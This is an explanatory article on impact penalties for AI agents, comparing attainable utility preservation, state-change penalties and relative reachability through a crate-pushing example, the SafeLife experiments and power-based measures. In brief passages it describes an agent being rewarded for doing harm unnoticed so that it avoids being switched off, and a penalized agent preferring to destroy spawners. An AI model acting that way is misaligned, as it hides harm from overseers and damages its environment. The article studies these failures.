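If the crate's position were the only quantity and every action were deterministic, this penalty would be 1 both for sliding the crate into the bay and for shoving it into the corner.

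The choice of features also determines which changes count as large. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If the features measured displaced mass, this would count as a far larger change than killing every human. They conclude that the features have to reflect what people care about.

Another measure in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper is closer to AUP. It calculates how much the expected value of each utility function in a large set depends on whether the AI was switched on. But expected values depend on what will happen, while AUP uses what the agent could bring about. Under the mark reward, this measure would therefore treat sliding the crate away and then idling the same as jamming the crate.

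### What to measure and what to compare it with

Designers can combine any measure of change with any baseline, so a comparison of two penalties has to keep these choices apart.

| Penalty | What it measures | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Levinstein | Features of the world | The AI was never switched on |
| State penalty in SafeLife | Contents of each cell | Starting state |
| Relative reachability in the 2019 gridworlds | How easily the agent can reach each state | Inaction |
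| AUP | Attainable utilities | Stepwise inaction |

A fault in the baseline can easily be mistaken for a fault in the measure. With the starting state baseline, for example, a moving clock can cause a penalty whether the penalty measures changes in states or in attainable utilities. In the crate comparisons below, both penalties use the stepwise baseline, so only the measure differs.

### Two pushes of one cell

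Suppose each push moves the crate by one cell. A state-change penalty on the crate's position is then 1 for both the slide and the shove. With a weight of β on this penalty, the robot gets 0.8 − β for the slide and 1 − β for the shove. It jams the crate if β is below 1, does nothing if β is above 1, and never chooses the slide at any weight.

AUP gives the two pushes different penalties, and the size of the difference depends on the discount factor γ. The optimal values for the three auxiliary rewards are as follows, where *v* = 1/(1 − γ) is the value of receiving a reward of 1 at every step.

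| Optimal value | Crate at M | Crate at L | Crate at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark reward | *v* | γ*v* | 0 |
| Bay reward | γ*v* | *v* | 0 |
| Corner reward | γ*v* | γ²*v* | *v* |

Sliding the crate from M to L changes the first two values by (1 − γ)*v*, which is 1, and the third by γ(1 − γ)*v*, which is γ. Shoving it from M to C changes them by *v*, γ*v* and (1 − γ)*v*, which add up to 2*v*. Each change takes effect one step later, so both sums get a factor of γ:

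$$\text{PENALTY}(\text{left})=\gamma(2+\gamma),\qquad \text{PENALTY}(\text{corner})=\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\frac{\text{PENALTY}(\text{corner})}{\text{PENALTY}(\text{left})}=\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)(2+\gamma)}$$

| γ | Slide | Shove | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 18 | 6.9 |
| 0.99 | 2.96 | 198 | 67 |

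As γ approaches 1, the penalty for the slide stays below 3, while the penalty for the shove grows without limit. As γ approaches 0, the ratio of the two penalties approaches 1, so AUP penalizes the two pushes almost equally.

There is a simple reason for this. When γ is tiny, the value of a state is almost exactly the reward for being in it now, so the penalty is close to

$$\gamma\sum_{i}\left|R_i(s_a)-R_i(s_\varnothing)\right|$$

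This is a state-change penalty whose features are the auxiliary rewards. AUP can distinguish a harmless push from a harmful one only if its Q-values cover a long enough horizon to reflect lost options.

The discount factor also determines how much a slow repair reduces the penalty. Suppose the robot could get a jammed crate back onto its mark in 20 steps. Under the mark reward, the penalty for the shove would then be 1 − γ²⁰ times the penalty for a permanent jam, which is 88% at γ = 0.9 but only 18% at γ = 0.99. With a short horizon, AUP penalizes the shove almost as much as if no repair were possible.

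The foresight here is that of the imagined agent that pursues the auxiliary rewards. AUP's definition uses the same γ for that agent and the real one, but Krakovna and colleagues give the penalty its own discount factor. Designers could therefore use a high γ in the penalty even when the agent learns its task best at a lower one. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues used 0.97 throughout, which *SafeLife 1.0* had recommended because agents learned the game well with it. At 0.97, the ratio for the two pushes is about 22.

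### A lost key and forty racks

The two pushes change the state by the same amount. The two kinds of penalty differ more clearly when the smaller change does more damage. Suppose the crate has a brake and the robot carries the only key to it. If the robot drops the key down a drain, the crate stays on its mark, but the robot can never move it again. The attainable utilities change from 10, 9 and 9 to 10, 0 and 0, so the penalty is 0.9 × 18 = 16.2.

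Suppose a button shifts forty storage racks by one cell, which blocks the robot's way to the crate until it presses the button again. The value under the mark reward doesn't change. Under the other two rewards, the robot needs one extra step, so each value falls from 9 to 8.1 and the penalty is 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62.

| Action | Total distance objects move, in cells | AUP penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Slide the crate into the bay | 1 | 2.61 |
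| Shove it into the corner | 1 | 18 |
| Drop the key down the drain | 1 | 16.2 |
| Shift the racks | 40 | 1.62 |

The state-change penalty is forty times as large for shifting the racks as for losing the key, while the AUP penalty is ten times as large for losing the key as for shifting the racks. An auxiliary reward for leaving the racks in place would add only 0.9 to the AUP penalty for shifting them, because the reversibility bound applies to that reward too.

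Designers could repair the state-change penalty by adding a heavily weighted feature for the key. But they would have to know beforehand that the key mattered, and they would need another feature for the next small object. None of the three auxiliary rewards is defined in terms of the key, but losing it still adds to the AUP penalty because the robot needs the key to pursue two of them.

### Relative reachability

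Penalties on reachability stand between these two approaches. They take the list of states as given, as a state-change penalty does, but they measure which of those states the agent can still get to. Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of state *y* from state *x* as

$$\text{Reach}(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y* under policy π. This is the attainable utility for *y*'s indicator reward if the agent can collect it only once.

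The simplest penalty of this kind is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. For the crate's three positions, it is 0.1 for the slide and 1 for the shove. Its weakness is that every irreversible action gets the maximum of 1, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one. In Krakovna and colleagues' grid with a crate, even the harmless push gets the maximum. The agent can push the crate back, but it ends up on the other side of the crate, so it can't reach the exact baseline state. The penalty failed in this grid with every baseline they tried, so the failure here comes from the reachability measure rather than the choice of baseline.

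*Relative reachability* instead averages the losses over all states:

$$d_{\text{RR}}(s;b)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\max\big(\text{Reach}(b;y)-\text{Reach}(s;y),\,0\big)$$

Under relative reachability, breaking a second vase adds to the penalty because it puts more states out of reach. If the crate's three positions are the only states, the slide makes M harder to reach by 0.1 and C by 0.09, for an average loss of about 0.063. The shove makes M unreachable, a loss of 1, and L unreachable, a loss of 0.9, for an average of about 0.633. The shove's penalty is exactly 10 times the slide's, and for any γ the ratio is 1/(1 − γ). Relative reachability therefore depends on foresight as much as AUP does, and its penalties for the two pushes also become equal as γ approaches 0.

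Relative reachability follows the same general recipe as AUP, and in that sense it is, as Turner and colleagues call it, a special case of AUP. In both, designers choose a set of rewards (for relative reachability, one indicator per state), compare the agent's attainable utilities with a baseline and summarize the differences. But relative reachability counts only losses, while AUP's absolute values also count gains, and in general no choice of auxiliary rewards removes this difference. If the designers keep the indicators but restore the absolute value, the average changes become about 0.097 and 0.667, and the ratio returns to AUP's 6.9.

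### The SafeLife comparison

In 2020, Turner and colleagues compared AUP with a state-change penalty in SafeLife, a game that adds an agent to Conway's Game of Life. In Conway's game, each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbors comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. SafeLife's agent can walk around, create or destroy living cells next to it, or do nothing, and small disturbances can spread far across the grid.

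Every level contains green patterns that the reward function ignores. The side-effect score compares their arrangement at the end of an episode with what it would have been if the agent had never acted, by measuring how much would have to move to turn one into the other. An agent that disturbs nothing scores 0, and each disturbed pattern adds roughly 4.

Turner and colleagues used four tasks. In three of them, the agent earned reward for building gray cells in marked areas. One of these tasks had few green cells, one had more, and one had *spawners*, which create yellow cells at random. In the fourth task, the agent earned reward for removing red cells. For each task, Turner and colleagues generated four sets of eight levels and trained the agents several times on each set, for five or six million steps per run.

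They trained two agents without a penalty, using different learning algorithms, and two AUP agents with different auxiliary rewards. The fifth agent, which they called *Naive*, lost reward roughly in proportion to the number of cells that differed from the start of the level. In *SafeLife 1.0*'s version of this penalty, the agent loses a fixed amount of reward when a cell's contents change from their starting state and regains it when it restores the cell.

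The table gives the results for the main AUP agent. The agent's reward and side effects are relative to those of the agent that used the same learning algorithm with no penalty.

| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects | State penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | Higher | 27.8% | Less reward, similarly low side effects |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% | Less reward, far fewer side effects |
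| Build, more green cells | Lower | 63% | Less reward, fewer side effects |
| Build, with spawners | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward |

The state penalty thus protected the green patterns better than AUP in two of the three tasks without spawners, because it was close to the hidden side-effect score the game uses. That score is a distance between states, and the state penalty counts changes to all cells, including the green ones. In a static level, the green cells would have stayed where they were if the agent had done nothing, so the starting state and the inaction baseline coincide. AUP's auxiliary reward was an arbitrary number computed from the screen, so AUP discouraged damage to green cells only if that damage changed how well the agent could raise the number.

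AUP's advantage in these tasks was higher reward. Turner and colleagues explain that the agent could move crates and put them back with little penalty, whereas the state penalty discouraged every such move. This explanation fits the crate example, but the side-effect score can't confirm it. The score counts damage to a green pattern the same whether or not the agent could easily rebuild it, so it doesn't test whether AUP penalized irreversible damage most heavily.

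With spawners, the state penalty failed because yellow cells kept appearing whatever the agent did. *SafeLife 1.0* had already reported that this random penalty overwhelmed the reward, and that such an agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them create new patterns. Much of this failure comes from using the starting state as the baseline. AUP and the state penalty differed in both measure and baseline, and none of the five agents combined a distance between states with the stepwise baseline. The comparison therefore shows that AUP beat one common penalty that takes little compute in a changing environment, but not how much of the advantage came from measuring abilities.

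The agents also used small networks, with three hidden layers. On one graphics processor, a training run took about eight hours with AUP and six with the state penalty. AUP's results varied considerably from one set of levels to another.

### The description behind the rewards

AUP still requires a description of the world, because auxiliary rewards are functions of the state and someone or something has to decide what a state records. If the robot scrapes a mural while passing, and no auxiliary reward depends on the wall, the AUP penalty is 0. A state-change penalty with a feature for the wall's color would penalize the damage. Similarly, as γ approaches 0, AUP becomes a state-change penalty on whatever the auxiliary rewards describe.

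AUP depends less on how the state is described. A state-change penalty measures only changes in the chosen features, so the designers must include everything that matters and weight it correctly. AUP also registers changes to things that no auxiliary reward describes, as long as the agent needs them to earn those rewards, as with the key. Nor does AUP depend on units in the same way. Recording the crate's position in centimeters instead of cells could multiply the state distance by a hundred, but it would leave every optimal value unchanged, provided that each situation kept its auxiliary rewards.

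The penalty is more likely to detect changes to tools, routes and machines than changes to murals, and more likely to detect nearby changes than distant ones. Turner and colleagues list as an open problem that an agent may affect distant parts of the world without changing its own auxiliary Q-values.

### Whose abilities count

The mural matters to people even if it is no use to the robot. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this objection there using the example of a vase. If a robot breaks the vase, the problem is that Filan can no longer put it on his table, and what the robot could have done with it seems irrelevant. Naiff and Goel call AUP and relative reachability *indexical* measures because both depend on what the agent itself can attain.

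An action can reduce the workers' abilities more than the robot's, or the robot's more than the workers'. Suppose the robot can lift the crate onto a high shelf and take it down again in one step, but the workers can't reach it there. Or suppose the robot hands the crate to the workers, who take it to a staff room that robots can't enter. The workers can return it in one step. The table gives the loss under the mark reward, first for the robot and then for the workers if they pursued the same reward without the robot's help.

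| Action | Robot's loss | Workers' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Slide the crate into the bay | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lift it onto the high shelf | 0.9 | 9 |
| Shove it into the corner | 9 | 9 |
| Hand it to the workers | 9 | 0.9 |

AUP treats the shelf like the bay, although the shelf is as bad for the workers as the corner. It also penalizes handing over the crate as heavily as jamming it. A state-change penalty can use features that don't concern the robot, so a penalty that counted the parts the workers take each day could distinguish the shelf from the bay.

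Adding more auxiliary rewards doesn't solve this. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) proves that if a learner's objective and inputs don't depend on what happens to another person, it learns the same behavior regardless of which outcomes harm that person. Similar reasoning applies to AUP. If two warehouses work identically for the robot, but workers can reach the shelf in only one, the robot gets the same penalties in both and behaves the same way.

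Turner's main reply is that the two sets of abilities usually overlap, though he conceded on AXRP that a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than a person. He also hoped that people's reactions would affect the penalty. If lifting the crate onto the shelf makes a worker switch the robot off, the robot's Q-values fall, and AUP penalizes the lift. But this works only if people notice the harm and respond in time. It also gives a capable agent a poor incentive, because a harmful action incurs a smaller penalty when nobody notices it.

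### Measuring other people's options

The alternative is to measure other people's abilities directly. Proposals for doing this differ in how much the designers must know about those people. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes an agent that projects some of its own rewards onto others, and presents this method as a complement to impact penalties. The method requires no knowledge of other people's real goals, but it assumes that they value similar things to the agent.

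*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent a set of value functions that others might have, with a probability for each. When the agent finishes, it receives its own reward plus a weighted share of the average value that others can expect from the state it leaves behind. In the paper's test environment, everyone needs the same key to enter a factory, and there are only two places to store it. This case is harder for AUP than the key in the drain, because a robot that walks off with the key keeps all its own options while everyone else loses theirs.

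A reward of this kind also encourages the agent to help. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues therefore offer a version that caps each final value at the starting value. The agent then loses reward for making others worse off but gains nothing for making them better off. As they note, the agent might still do harm and then just enough good to make up for it.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure *empowerment*, the amount of information that a person's actions carry about the state several steps later. This measure does not refer to goals. If someone chooses equally often among four actions that lead to four different states, their empowerment is 2 bits. It falls to 0 if an assistant's behavior makes all four actions lead to the same state. This can happen even when the assistant or someone else brings about the state the person wants, so reachability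 measures can miss the loss of influence.

Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase one user's empowerment in grids with movable boxes, and measured the effect on a bystander. Compared with a reference assistant, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even on the same layouts.

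Empowerment counts influence without asking what it is good for. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead measure people's power to pursue a wide range of possible goals. In a later version, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from the discounted probability *C* that a person will attain a goal *g* if they pursue it, which they describe as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. With the setting they favor, a person's power is

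$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_g(s)^2$$

A worker's possible goals are to have the crate on its mark, in the bay, in the corner or on the shelf. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a robot that never helps, this measure is 1.39 bits when the crate is on its mark, 1.30 bits when it is in the bay, and 0 when it is in the corner or on the shelf. The measure therefore groups the shelf with the corner, as the workers would.

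Heitzig and Potham combine these figures across people in a way that favors those with the least power, and the AI tries to increase the total over time. Their proposal therefore replaces the primary reward, whereas AUP restrains an agent that has another task. Their proposal also needs a model of how people would act for each possible goal, including how much they understand about the AI, while AUP needs only the agent's own actions. If that model is wrong, the AI may protect options that people don't know how to use.

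Designers who know which outcomes count as harm can specify them directly. Balogh gives an agent a fixed list of harms in a small simulated world where people ask for water. The agent scores each action by how much harm it could still avoid afterwards, and a veto rules out low-scoring actions whenever a better one exists. Unlike a penalty with a fixed weight, the veto holds no matter how large the agent's own reward becomes. But the designers have to write the list, which AUP was meant to make unnecessary.

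Like AUP, a penalty on harm to others can also discourage useful work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested how AI agents built on language models respond to requests for favors that could harm an absent team. Penalizing the harmful favors cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favors granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports of the errors that earlier favors had caused seemed instead to help the agents find safer ways to grant the favors.
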